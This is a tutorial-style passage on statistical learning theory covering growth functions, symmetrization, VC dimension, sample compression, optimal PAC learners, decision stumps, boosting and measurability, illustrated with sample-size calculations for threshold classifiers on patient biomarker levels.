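The proofs for thresholds have so far relied on the order of the real line, but most classes have no such order. The general theory, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971, uses only the number of different labellings a class produces on a finite set of points, and this number replaces |H|.

On m patients with distinct levels, the uncountably many thresholds produce only m + 1 labellings, one for each possible number of patients labelled 1. With 100 patients, that is 101 of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labellings. For any class H, the growth function Π_H(m) is the largest number of labellings that H produces on any m points. It is at most |H| and at most 2^m.

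### Why m + 1 cannot simply replace |H|

The finite-class proof no longer works if we put m + 1 in place of |H|, so it does not justify the resulting condition, (m + 1)(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, which 158 patients satisfy at ε = δ = 0.05. A cut-off's true error depends on patients outside the sample, so the labelling of the sample does not determine it. Consider again the five patients with levels 2.1, 3.4, 4.0, 5.2 and 7.7, of whom the lowest three are ill. Every cut-off from 4.0 up to but not including 5.2 gives them the same labels. If levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the true cut-off is 5, the true errors of these cut-offs range from 0 to 0.1, so at ε = 0.05 some are bad and others are not.

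The estimate (1 − ε)^m holds only for a hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn. If we represent each group by its worst cut-off, the representatives depend on the sample because the groups do, so we cannot apply the estimate to them.

### A second sample

Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided both problems by symmetrization, which is also the first step in Zou's proof for thresholds. Symmetrization adds an imaginary second sample T of m more examples from the same distribution. The proof then uses mistakes on T in place of the true error, since they depend on only finitely many points. The version below follows Blumer and colleagues, who simplified the argument for the realizable setting.

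Call a sample S misleading if some hypothesis with true error above ε makes no mistakes on it. Let B be the event that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on S but at least εm/2 mistakes on T.

Suppose S is misleading, and pick a bad hypothesis h that fits it. T is independent of S and therefore of h, so h makes more than εm mistakes on T on average. It makes at least half that many with probability at least 1/2, provided m ≥ 2/ε. Hence

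Pr(S is misleading) ≤ 2 Pr(B).

Now suppose we first draw all 2m examples and arrange them in m pairs, then toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into S and which into T. Since the examples are independent and have the same distribution, this doesn't change the joint distribution of S and T.

With the 2m examples fixed, only the coins are random. H produces at most Π_H(2m) labellings of these examples, and hypotheses with the same labelling make the same mistakes on them. A labelling with l mistakes, where l is at least εm/2, can bring about B only if the coins send all l mistakes to T. That is impossible if both members of some pair are mistakes. Otherwise it has probability 2^(−l), which is at most 2^(−εm/2).

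The list of labellings is complete before we toss any coin, so the union bound applies to it:

Pr(S is misleading) ≤ 2 Π_H(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

This holds for every choice of the 2m examples, so it also holds on average over them. (If m < 2/ε, the right-hand side is above 1 and the bound is trivially true.) Blumer and colleagues shuffle all 2m examples instead of swapping within pairs, which gives the same bound.

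For thresholds Π_H(2m) is 2m + 1, so a sample is large enough for every consistent learner if

2(2m + 1) 2^(−εm/2) ≤ δ.

At the running values the smallest such sample has 625 patients.

### Where the extra examples come from

The interval proof needed only 72 patients for the same guarantee. Its bound, 2(1 − ε)^m, falls by a factor of e with every 19.5 additional patients, while 2^(−εm/2) needs 57.7 for the same drop. This slower decline makes the sample about three times as large. One cause is that the growth-function proof requires a bad hypothesis to make only half as many mistakes on T as it makes on average.

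The number in front of the exponential, which is 2 in the interval proof and 2,502 here, accounts for another factor of about three. It is larger here because the union bound treats the bad events of 1,251 labellings as if they never overlapped. The bound was loose for the same reason on the fine grid of cut-offs, but the number of labellings grows only in proportion to m, and the exponential soon outweighs it.

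Blumer and colleagues' general theorem needs still more examples. For a class of VC dimension d, they prove that any consistent learner succeeds with

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

With d = 1, the formula gives 1,284 patients. The additional slack comes from simplifying the algebra. The derivation first replaces 2m + 1 by 2em, or about 5.4m, in the estimate of the growth function, which raises 625 to 688. It then splits the exponent into two equal halves, one for δ and one for the number of labellings, and the labelling half alone requires 992. Solving that condition for m in closed form raises the figure to 1,284. The formula is convenient because it covers every class of a given dimension, but counting the labellings directly is worthwhile for any particular class.

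### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2^n labellings of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

Thresholds shatter any single point, since a cut-off can lie on either side of it. They shatter no pair a < b, because a threshold that labels b as 1 also labels a as 1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Blumer and colleagues work out several other cases:

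- Intervals on the line have dimension 2. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and omits the middle one.
- Unions of at most s intervals have dimension 2s, so the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite dimension.
- Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 2n in n-dimensional space. The "medium build" class has dimension 4.
- Half-spaces in n dimensions, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary, have dimension n + 1.

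A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d hypotheses. The dimension can be far smaller. For thresholds on a grid of a billion cut-offs, log₂|H| is about 30 but the VC dimension is 1, so refining the grid does not increase a bound based on VC dimension.

Sauer's lemma links the dimension to the growth function. If H has VC dimension d, then

Π_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

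where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 the sum is at most (em/d)^d. The growth function therefore either equals 2^m for every m or is eventually bounded by a polynomial. The rectangles in the plane produce at most 4,087,976 labellings of 100 points.

The proof is by induction on m. Deleting one point x from the set merges labellings that differ only at x. By induction, the number of labellings of the remaining m − 1 points is at most the sum above with m − 1 in place of m. The merging removes one labelling for each labelling of these m − 1 points that H extends to x in both ways. The labellings that extend in both ways cannot shatter d points, because H would then shatter those d points together with x. Their number is therefore at most the sum for m − 1 points and dimension d − 1, and adding the two sums gives the result. For thresholds, deleting a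 point merges exactly one pair of labellings, so each new point adds one labelling and the bound m + 1 is exact.

In the double-sample bound, 2^(−εm/2) shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so finite VC dimension is enough for learnability, subject to a measurability condition that thresholds satisfy. Under that condition, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, the success of every ERM learner, and PAC learnability are equivalent properties of a class. Ben-David (2018), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, calls this equivalence arguably the most influential consequence of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's analysis.

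The proof that learnability implies finite VC dimension reuses the coin-tossing argument used for the class of all labellings of the whole numbers. If the dimension is infinite, then for every m the class shatters some set of 2m points, and the argument applies to that set unchanged. The argument holds for any learner, including one that returns hypotheses from outside the class.

### A one-parameter class that is not learnable

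A threshold has one real parameter and VC dimension 1, and half-spaces in n dimensions need about as many parameters as their dimension. One might guess that the VC dimension always counts parameters. The following class is a counterexample. For each real number ω, let

h_ω(x) = 1 if sin(ωx) > 0, and h_ω(x) = 0 otherwise.

The class has as many members as there are thresholds, but it shatters the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) for every n. Given any labels y_1, …, y_n for these points, let b_i = 1 − y_i and write down the binary fraction

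r = 0.b_1 b_2 … b_n 1.

We set ω = 2πr. Multiplying r by 2^(i−1) moves the binary point i − 1 places to the right, which leaves the fractional part 0.b_i … b_n 1. The sine function repeats every 2π, so sin(ω2^(i−1)) is positive if this fractional part is between 0 and 1/2 and negative if it is between 1/2 and 1. The final digit 1 ensures that the fractional part is never exactly 0 or 1/2. So the sine is positive exactly when b_i = 0, which means y_i = 1. For example, to give the points 1, 2 and 4 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we take r = 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16, and ω = 5π/8.

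The VC dimension is infinite, and the class is not PAC learnable. It differs from thresholds in how often a point's label can change as the parameter varies. As t moves along the line, the label of each point changes once, so m points allow m changes and m + 1 labellings. As ω moves from 0 to 2π, the label of the point 2^(n−1) alone changes 2^n − 1 times, which allows all 2^n labellings.

Rounding the parameter to 64 bits also affects the two classes differently. Thresholds still have VC dimension 1, so the 948 examples given by the finite-class theorem are far more than necessary. The sine class still shatters 63 points, so a learner has to find out most of the bits of r.

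### Lower bounds

Upper bounds from different proofs can differ by large factors, so it helps to have a lower bound on the sample size that any learner needs. Blumer and colleagues derive one from a distribution on two points. For thresholds, suppose a patient's level is 2 with probability just above 0.05 and otherwise 1. The cut-offs 1 and 2 then disagree only at level 2. With probability above 0.05, all patients in a sample of 58 have level 1. The learner then has no information about the correct label for level 2, and whichever label it chooses gives a true error above 0.05 for one of the two cut-offs.

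So no deterministic learner can meet the guarantee with 58 patients. The learner that returns the largest positive level meets it with 59 when levels and cut-offs are at least 0, which makes 59 the exact sample complexity for deterministic learners in that setting. Blumer and colleagues state their result in the simpler form ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), which gives 57.

This limit does not depend on the dimension. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that every learner needs at least

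(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples if d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. They take d points that the class shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the others. A sample below the stated size usually contains at most half of the rare points. If coin tosses determine the labels, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen points on average, so its average error is at least 2ε. The error is at most 8ε, because we can assume that the learner is right about the common point. An average of 2ε is then possible only if the error exceeds ε with probability above 1/7.

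With d = 1 the formula gives zero, so it adds nothing for thresholds. It matters more for the sine class with r stored in 64 bits, which shatters a set of 63 points. By a variant that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues mention, every learner given fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples has an average error of at least ε for some distribution and target. For the sine class, 228 examples are therefore not enough to bring the average error below 5 percent for every distribution and target. The bound 1/(m + 1) on the average error shows that 19 examples are enough to keep it to at most 5 percent for thresholds stored in the same format.

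Together, the two lower bounds have order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, while Blumer and colleagues' upper bound has order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner could always avoid the ln(1/ε) factor, and the question stayed open for more than 25 years.

### Rebuilding a threshold from one example

Sample compression also reduces the union to finitely many events, without a second sample. The learner that returns the largest positive level uses the whole sample to find that level, but one example is enough to specify its output. A sample compression scheme of size k, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986, consists of two functions. The first selects at most k examples from any sample that some hypothesis in the class labels correctly. The second builds a hypothesis from the selected examples alone, and this hypothesis must label the whole sample correctly.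 Floyd and Warmuth (1995) prove in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that any class with a scheme of fixed size is PAC learnable.

For thresholds, suppose the kept example is number 17 in the sample. The rebuilt cut-off depends only on that example, and the other m − 1 examples are independent of it. If the cut-off has true error above ε, it fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−1). The learner might keep any of the m examples, or none if nobody in the sample is ill, so the union bound has m + 1 terms:

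Pr(the output is bad) ≤ (1 − ε)^m + m(1 − ε)^(m−1).

At the running values, 159 patients are enough, only one more than we got by invalidly substituting m + 1 for |H|. The list of events is legitimate here because it runs over positions in the sample, which we know before drawing the sample.

For a scheme of size k, the bound is the sum of C(m, i)(1 − ε)^(m−i) for i from 0 to k. The rectangles in the plane have a scheme of size 4, which keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples. The formula gives 483 examples, compared with 351 from the four-strip proof and 5,135 from the general VC bound.

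In all these cases the size of the scheme equals the VC dimension. Floyd and Warmuth prove that a scheme of this size exists for every maximum class, meaning a class that attains equality in Sauer's lemma on every finite set, such as the class of unions of at most n intervals. When they wrote, it was an open question whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size at most a constant times d, and Ben-David still listed it as open in 2018.

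Ben-David shows that when a class has VC dimension 1, one sampled example, even without its label, is always enough to rebuild a hypothesis that fits the sample. For any fixed hypothesis f in the class, a point x comes before y if every hypothesis that disagrees with f at y also disagrees with f at x. When the dimension is 1, the points before any given point form a chain, so the order looks like a tree. Each hypothesis differs from f on an initial part of one branch, so the last sampled point on which f is wrong is enough.

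For thresholds with f = h_5, the tree has two branches, one running up from 5 and the other down. If h_5 wrongly labels patients at 5.4 and 6.1, the scheme keeps 6.1 and reverses h_5's labels for everyone above 5 and up to 6.1. Every class of VC dimension 1 has a tree structure of this kind, so thresholds are a more typical example than they may seem.

### Removing the logarithm

The interval proof avoids the factor ln(1/ε), but for some classes the factor is unavoidable. Suppose there are 19 points with probability 1/19 each, and H contains the function that is 0 everywhere and the 19 functions that are 1 at a single point. Like the class of thresholds, H has VC dimension 1. If the target is 0 everywhere, a consistent learner may return a function that is 1 at a point it has not yet seen, and that function has error 1/19, slightly above ε = 0.05. The learner can therefore fail until it has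 seen all 19 points. Seeing them all with probability 0.95 takes 110 examples, compared with the 72 needed for thresholds. At ε = 0.001, the same construction with 999 points needs about 9,900 examples, compared with 3,688. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) cites classes of this form, with up to d exceptional points, as cases where the standard bound is tight.

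In this example, the learner can avoid the problem by choosing a better consistent hypothesis, such as the zero function until it sees a 1. But for some classes, every learner that returns a member of the class needs the extra factor. An optimal learner must then return something outside the class, usually a majority vote.

Voting helps because hypotheses trained on different data seldom make the same mistakes. Suppose ĥ has a true error of 10 percent, and ĝ fits 1,000 examples that played no part in training ĥ. About 100 of those examples fall in the region where ĥ is wrong, and ĝ is right on all of them. Within that region, ĝ is a consistent hypothesis with 100 examples, so it is rarely wrong there. By the classical bound, the probability that both are wrong on a fresh example has order

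(d ln(em/d) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where n is the number of examples that ĝ fits and m is the number among them on which ĥ is wrong. If the error of ĥ is already a constant multiple of d/n, then m/d is about constant, and the logarithm is too.

Hans Simon used this idea in 2015 to reduce the logarithm to a very slowly growing function. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the extra factor completely by using a recursive procedure to select heavily overlapping parts of the sample and training the voters on them. A sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is therefore enough for every class of VC dimension d.

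Hanneke's procedure needs 59,049 voters for a sample of about a million. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a standard method from 1996, achieves the same order of error. Bagging draws random subsamples with replacement, trains a consistent hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2m/δ) subsamples, or 316 for the same sample at δ = 0.05. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) also attains the optimal error with a number of voters that grows only logarithmically in m, and bounds the time needed to train them.

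These proofs still apply the classical bound for consistent hypotheses inside each region. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from leave-one-out errors. A leave-one-out error occurs when a learner trained on all but one of n labelled examples predicts the wrong label for the remaining one. For thresholds, the learner that returns the largest positive level makes this error for at most one of the n examples, the largest positive one. Among m training patients and one new patient, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the average error after m examples is at most 1/(m + 1), the same bound we obtained earlier by integration.

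For general classes, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed a learner with at most d leave-one-out errors. It uses the one-inclusion graph, whose vertices are the labellings that the class produces on the n instances. An edge joins two labellings that differ at a single instance. When the hidden label could be either 0 or 1, the two possible labellings are the ends of an edge, and the learner chooses one of them. It can make these choices so that, for any labelling, it chooses the other end on at most d of that labelling's edges. For thresholds the graph is a path, and choosing the same direction along every edge gives at most one error.

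This bounds the average error by d/(m + 1), but a bound on the average gives a poor guarantee at small δ. Aden-Ali and colleagues train the learner on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and combine the results by a vote. The expected error at stage t is about d/t. These errors would sum to roughly d ln n over all t, but they sum to only about d ln 4 over the range used. The combined predictor has error at most 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

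For thresholds at δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows.

| Source of the bound | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two intervals beside the true cut-off | 72 | 3,688 |
| Compression to one example | 159 | 12,418 |
| Second sample, 2m + 1 labellings | 625 | 43,459 |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | about 900 | about 45,200 |
| Blumer and colleagues, general bound | 1,284 | 109,330 |

From the left column to the right, ε falls by a factor of 50. The interval bound and Aden-Ali and colleagues' bound grow by about the same factor, while the others grow by factors of 70 to 85 because of the logarithm. A bound of optimal order can still have a large constant, and for thresholds none of the general methods gives a bound close to the one from the direct proof.

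Some newer results have even larger constants. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that splitting the sample into three equal blocks, training one consistent hypothesis on each and taking a majority vote is enough. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three hypotheses are wrong, so they bound the probability that two independently trained hypotheses are both wrong. Their constant is 10^7, which would mean about 800 million patients at the running values. For thresholds, the majority vote of three cut-offs is the middle one, so the resulting classifier is also a threshold.

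In the agnostic setting, ERM already achieves the optimal order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² when the best error in the class, L*, may be large. What happens between this case and L* = 0 remained unclear until Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess error from m examples is at most a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

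The learner does not need to know L*. The bound matches a lower bound for every value of L*, up to the constant, which is in the hundreds of millions. The corresponding bounds for ERM contain extra logarithmic factors, which matter most when L* is small but not zero. Zou adapted this work's prediction-combining method to partial concept classes.

### Half-spaces and thresholds in both directions

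The optimal learners leave open whether ordinary consistent learners need the logarithm for the classes that people use in practice. Kontorovich and Larsen show that they do for half-spaces whose boundary may lie anywhere, even when the boundary is a straight line in the plane. In two or more dimensions, there are distributions for which, with at least some constant probability, some consistent half-space has an error of order d ln(m/d)/m, where d is now the number of dimensions.

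It disappears if the lines in the plane must pass through the origin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent half-plane of this kind has error at most ln(2/δ)/m. This case includes thresholds whose direction is unknown. If we represent a level x by the point (x, 1), a line through the origin separates low levels from high ones, and either side can have the label 1.

Kontorovich and Larsen's proof is the interval proof on a circle. We start from the true rule, which labels levels of at most 5 as ill, and raise the cut-off. The rule is wrong on more and more levels above 5, until it labels everyone ill. We then move to the reversed rules, which label levels above s as ill, and raise s from below all levels towards 5. These rules are wrong on everything above 5 and on more and more levels below it. The error regions along this route are nested, as they are if we start by lowering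 the cut-off instead. Two events therefore cover all bad rules, and the failure probability is again at most 2(1 − ε)^m. Allowing both directions raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2, but 72 patients are still enough.

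## Decision stumps: a finite choice of feature and an infinite choice of cut

Suppose the scientist now measures k proteins in each patient, and the disease depends on only one of them. She doesn't know which protein it is, where the cut-off lies, or whether ill patients have low or high levels of it. She is looking for a decision stump. The stumps on k features form 2k families of thresholds, one for each combination of feature and direction. The union bound can cover the choice of family because that choice is finite. Each family still contains uncountably many cuts, and these need an argument based on nested events.

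### Cuts on the wrong feature

Within the family that contains the target, the interval proof works as before. But a consistent learner might return a stump on another feature, where the error regions are not nested. Suppose two proteins have independent levels x_1 and x_2, each spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a patient is ill exactly when x_1 ≤ 5. A stump that labels patients ill when x_2 ≤ t has a true error of 1/2 for every t. Consider the cuts t = 3 and t = 7 and a patient with x_2 = 5. Only the cut at 7 is wrong if the patient is healthy, and only the cut at 3 is wrong if the patient is ill, so neither error region contains the other.

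For a stump that outputs 1 when x_j ≤ t, the false alarms are the healthy patients with x_j ≤ t, and the missed cases are the ill patients with x_j > t. As t rises, the false-alarm region grows and the missed-case region shrinks, so the regions of each kind are nested. If the true error is above ε, at least one of the two regions has probability above ε/2. Blumer and colleagues divided the error of a rectangle among its four sides in a similar way.

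If the distribution has atoms, we need some care in choosing the set that the sample has to hit. For the false alarms, let a be the infimum of the cuts whose false-alarm region has probability above ε/2. The set of healthy patients with x_j ≤ a is the intersection of the regions for cuts just above a, so it has probability at least ε/2. Every cut with too many false alarms is at least a, so its region contains this set.

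For the missed cases, let b be the supremum of the cuts whose missed region has probability above ε/2. We need the set of ill patients with x_j ≥ b. This set is the intersection of the missed regions for cuts just below b, so its probability is at least ε/2. The cut b does not miss too many cases, because if it did, so would cuts slightly above it, and b would not be the supremum. Every cut that misses too many is therefore below b and misses the whole set. The proof could fail if the set left out patients exactly at b. For example, if 10 percent of the population is ill with a level of exactly 6 and no ill patient has a higher level, then b = 6 at ε = 0.05, and the set of ill patients with x_j > 6 is empty.

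A bad stump can therefore fit the sample only if the sample misses one of two fixed sets for its family, each of probability at least ε/2. The same argument works for the reversed direction. The union bound over 2k families with two sets each gives

Pr(some bad stump fits the sample) ≤ 4k(1 − ε/2)^m ≤ 4k e^(−εm/2),

so a sample of size

m ≥ (2/ε) ln(4k/δ)

is enough for any consistent learner. At ε = δ = 0.05 this is 268 patients for 10 proteins and 452 for 1,000.

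The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of features, just as the finite-class bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. The infinite choice of cut adds only a constant factor inside the logarithm and the factor 2 in front. If we instead stored each cut in 64 bits and applied the finite-class theorem, we would get 1,008 and 1,100 patients.

### How much the choice of feature costs

We can avoid most of the factor 2 in front. It arises because the proof uses only one of the two error regions, although a bad stump fits the sample only if the sample misses both. We round the probability of false alarms down to a multiple of ε/10, say iε/10, with i at most 9. The missed cases then have probability at least (9 − i)ε/10. For each i we can choose two fixed sets as before, one of healthy and one of ill patients, with a combined probability of at least 0.9ε. With ten values of i in each family,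 the bound becomes 20k e^(−0.9εm), which lowers the sample sizes to 185 for 10 features and 287 for 1,000.

The ln k term can't be removed for arbitrary consistent learners. Suppose everyone is healthy, and each of 1,000 features independently equals 1 with probability just above 0.05 and 0 otherwise. For every feature, the stump that labels patients ill when x_j > 0.5 is bad. Each of these stumps fits m patients with probability about 0.95^m, independently of the others. With 192 patients, at least one bad stump fits with probability 0.051, so the guarantee fails. The union bound is nearly exact in this case, as in Langford's example of independent classifiers.

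### Stumps with noisy labels

With noisy labels, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all the cuts in one family, with a failure probability of at most 4e^(−mε²/2) for deviations above ε. Summing over the 2k families shows that

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(8k/δ)

examples bring every stump's sample error within ε of its true error. For a deviation of 0.05 this is 5,903 patients with 10 features and 9,587 with 1,000.

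Half of the families are redundant because a reversed stump is wrong exactly where the original is right. Its sample error therefore differs from its true error by the same amount as the original's, but in the opposite direction. Replacing 8k with 4k gives 5,348 and 9,032.

If ERM's excess error only needs to be at most 0.05, the one-sided argument used earlier for thresholds requires 12,077 patients for 10 features and 20,323 for 1,000. A general formula can require far more. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses a VC-dimension bound for stumps on a single feature in one direction. To estimate every error to within 0.025, that bound requires about 1.7 million examples, while the inequality for distribution functions requires 14,023.

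### Labellings and VC dimension

On m patients, a cut on one feature can separate a lower group from an upper group in at most m − 1 ways. Each split gives two labellings, one for each direction, and there are also the two labellings that treat everyone alike. The growth function of stumps is therefore at most

2(k(m − 1) + 1).

If stumps shatter d patients, this number must be at least 2^d when m = d, so d ≤ log₂ k + log₂ d + 1. For a lower bound, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest taking n patients and k = 2^n yes-or-no features, one for each way of dividing the patients. Every labelling then matches some feature, so stumps shatter all n = log₂ k patients. The VC dimension is thus of order log k, compared with k + 1 for half-spaces.

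Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2020), in *Decision trees as partitioning machines to characterize their generalization properties*, found the exact value. The VC dimension of stumps on k real-valued features is the largest d such that

C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) ≤ 2k,

where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The upper bound has a short proof. As the cut moves through one family, the set of patients labelled 1 only grows or only shrinks, so each family produces at most one set of any given size. All 2k families together produce at most 2k sets of size ⌊d/2⌋, but shattering requires all C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) of them.

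Showing that this many features are enough is harder, because their orderings must also cover the sets of every other size. For example, three features can shatter four patients A, B, C and D if they rank the patients as ABCD, BDAC and ADBC. Cutting each ranking in the middle gives the three ways to divide the patients into pairs, and cutting off the first or last patient isolates each of the four. Gey (2012), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts*, had proved the corresponding result for cuts in one direction, where k replaces 2k. The table compares both exact values with the bound from counting labellings.

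| Features k | One direction | Both directions | Bound from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 23 | 25 |

Leboeuf and colleagues also give a tighter bound on the number of labellings. With 1,000 features and 20 patients, their bound is 28,702, compared with 38,002 from the simple count. With 452 patients the improvement is below half a percent, so the simple count is good enough for most sample-size calculations.

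In the realizable setting, the second-sample argument with the simple count shows that 813 examples are enough for 10 features and 1,096 for 1,000. Blumer and colleagues' general formula, with the exact VC dimensions of 6 and 13, gives 7,702 and 16,687. The direct proof again gives much smaller sample sizes than the general theory, but the VC dimension also limits what any learner can do. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' lower bound implies that no learner can keep its average error below 5 percent on every stump problem with 1,000 features if it sees only 44 examples.

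A stump is a decision tree with two leaves, and the counting extends to larger trees. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) show that trees of a fixed shape with L leaves have VC dimension of order at most L log(Lk). They used their bounds to prune trained trees, and on 25 data sets this worked better than two standard pruning methods. They also treat features without an order, such as blood group. A stump on such a feature tests whether the patient is in one particular category, so with finitely many categories the class is finite and the theorem for finite classes applies.

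### Finding the best stump

As with thresholds, ERM has to compare at most m + 1 cuts on each of the k features. Computing the sample error separately for every cut would take time proportional to km². Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead sort the examples by each feature in turn and update a running count of mistakes as the cut moves. This works because moving the cut past one example changes only that example's prediction.

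For the six patients with levels 2.1, 3.4, 4.0, 5.2, 6.0 and 7.7 and labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, a cut below all levels makes four mistakes. As the cut moves up past each patient, the number of mistakes becomes 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The minimum of one mistake occurs with a cut just above 4.0 or just above 6.0. The same scan also gives the number of mistakes for the reversed direction, which is six minus the number for the original direction at each cut. If several patients have the same level, the algorithm must pass all of them before it compares errors, since no cut can separate them.

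After sorting, the scan takes about km steps, or 452,000 for 452 patients and 1,000 features. To handle weighted examples, the learner adds or subtracts each example's weight instead of 1. Sorting adds a factor of order log m, but the learner needs to sort only once, even if it later scans the same data many times with different weights.

### When the learner chooses which labels to buy

The difficulty of finding the feature changes if the scientist has n unlabelled patients and we count the diagnoses she requests. On one feature whose direction she knows, binary search finds the cut with about log₂ n diagnoses. For k features, *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) uses, as a building block for trees, an algorithm that finds all n labels with on the order of k + log n diagnoses, so the dependence on k is now linear.

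To see why, take 2k patients, each of whom has the single highest or lowest level of one protein, and suppose all of them are healthy. For each patient there is a stump that labels only that patient ill. A diagnosis of "healthy" rules out only one of these stumps, so the scientist has to test all 2k patients to rule them all out. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) restates a lower bound by Hanneke and Yang that makes this precise. If some error ε is acceptable, the number of tests stops growing linearly with k once k reaches about 1/ε, because each of the 2k patients can then make up less than a fraction ε of the population.

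### Stumps in boosting

A single stump is often too simple to be accurate. AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, trains stumps one after another on the same sample, giving more weight to the examples the latest stump got wrong. If every stump has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, the training error of their combined vote after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). With γ = 0.1 and 452 patients, 306 rounds are enough to remove all training mistakes.

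Stumps suit this procedure because the scan quickly finds the stump with exactly the lowest weighted error in every round. Viola (2001) describes the same sorted scan for detecting faces, where each feature compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count at most about 1.3 million such features for images of 24 by 24 pixels, yet the VC dimension of the stumps is still at most 23. Each stump also uses only one feature, so users can add up the voting weights for each feature to see which features matter. *Interpretable Classification of Time Series Using Euler Characteristic Surfaces* (2026) uses AdaBoost with stumps for this reason and displays the weights as a heatmap.

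A low VC dimension also helps the combined classifier generalize. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proves that its true error is at most of order

d ln(mγ²/d)/(mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m,

where d is the VC dimension of the class that supplies the weak classifiers. The bound does not grow with the number of rounds, and for some classes it matches a known lower bound. Høgsgaard credits the idea for the main step of the proof to interactions with ChatGPT 5.5.

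For stumps in particular, VC dimension is a poor guide to how much boosting can express. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) studies the largest set of points on which, for every labelling and every weighting, some stump has weighted error at most (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 1, the size of this set is the ordinary VC dimension. For smaller γ, the size determines, up to a constant factor in γ, how many examples boosting needs. With k features, where k is at most 1/γ², the size is of order √k/γ, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.01, going from 100 to 10,000 features therefore makes the set roughly ten times as large, although the VC dimension only rises from 9 to 16.

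The upper bound again uses the order of the cuts. Each of the k features ranks the n points, and a stump labels an initial or final stretch of the ranking 1. A theorem on families of rankings gives a labelling where the numbers of ones and zeros in every such stretch differ by at most order √k log n. Under equal weights, every stump is then right on at most slightly more than half of the points. A stump can therefore have an advantage of γ only if γn is at most of order √k log n, which limits n.

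## Where measurability enters the proof, and why thresholds pass

The proofs for thresholds and stumps bound the probability that some bad cut-off fits the sample. This event has a probability only if it is measurable, which must be proved separately when the class is uncountable. Blumer and colleagues made measurability an explicit condition of their theorem. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, found that proofs of the agnostic version often rely on it without stating it as an assumption. Short checks show that thresholds and stumps meet the condition.

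### Three probabilities that have to exist

Each hypothesis h needs a true error, so the instances that h labels 1 must form a measurable set.

The bad event must also have a probability. In the realizable setting, it is a union of one event for each bad hypothesis. In the agnostic setting, it is the event that the largest gap between sample error and true error, taken as a supremum over the whole class, exceeds ε. This gap must be a measurable function of the sample, which means that for every number c, the samples on which the gap exceeds c form a measurable set.

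Finally, the PAC guarantee concerns the hypothesis the learner returns, so the samples on which that hypothesis has true error at most ε must form a measurable set. Whether they do depends on how the learner chooses the hypothesis.

For a finite class, only the hypotheses need to be checked for measurability. If each is measurable, the bad event is a finite union of measurable events, and the largest of the finitely many gaps is measurable. The learner is also measurable if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first minimizer on a list, because finitely many comparisons of sample errors then define the set of samples on which it returns a given hypothesis.

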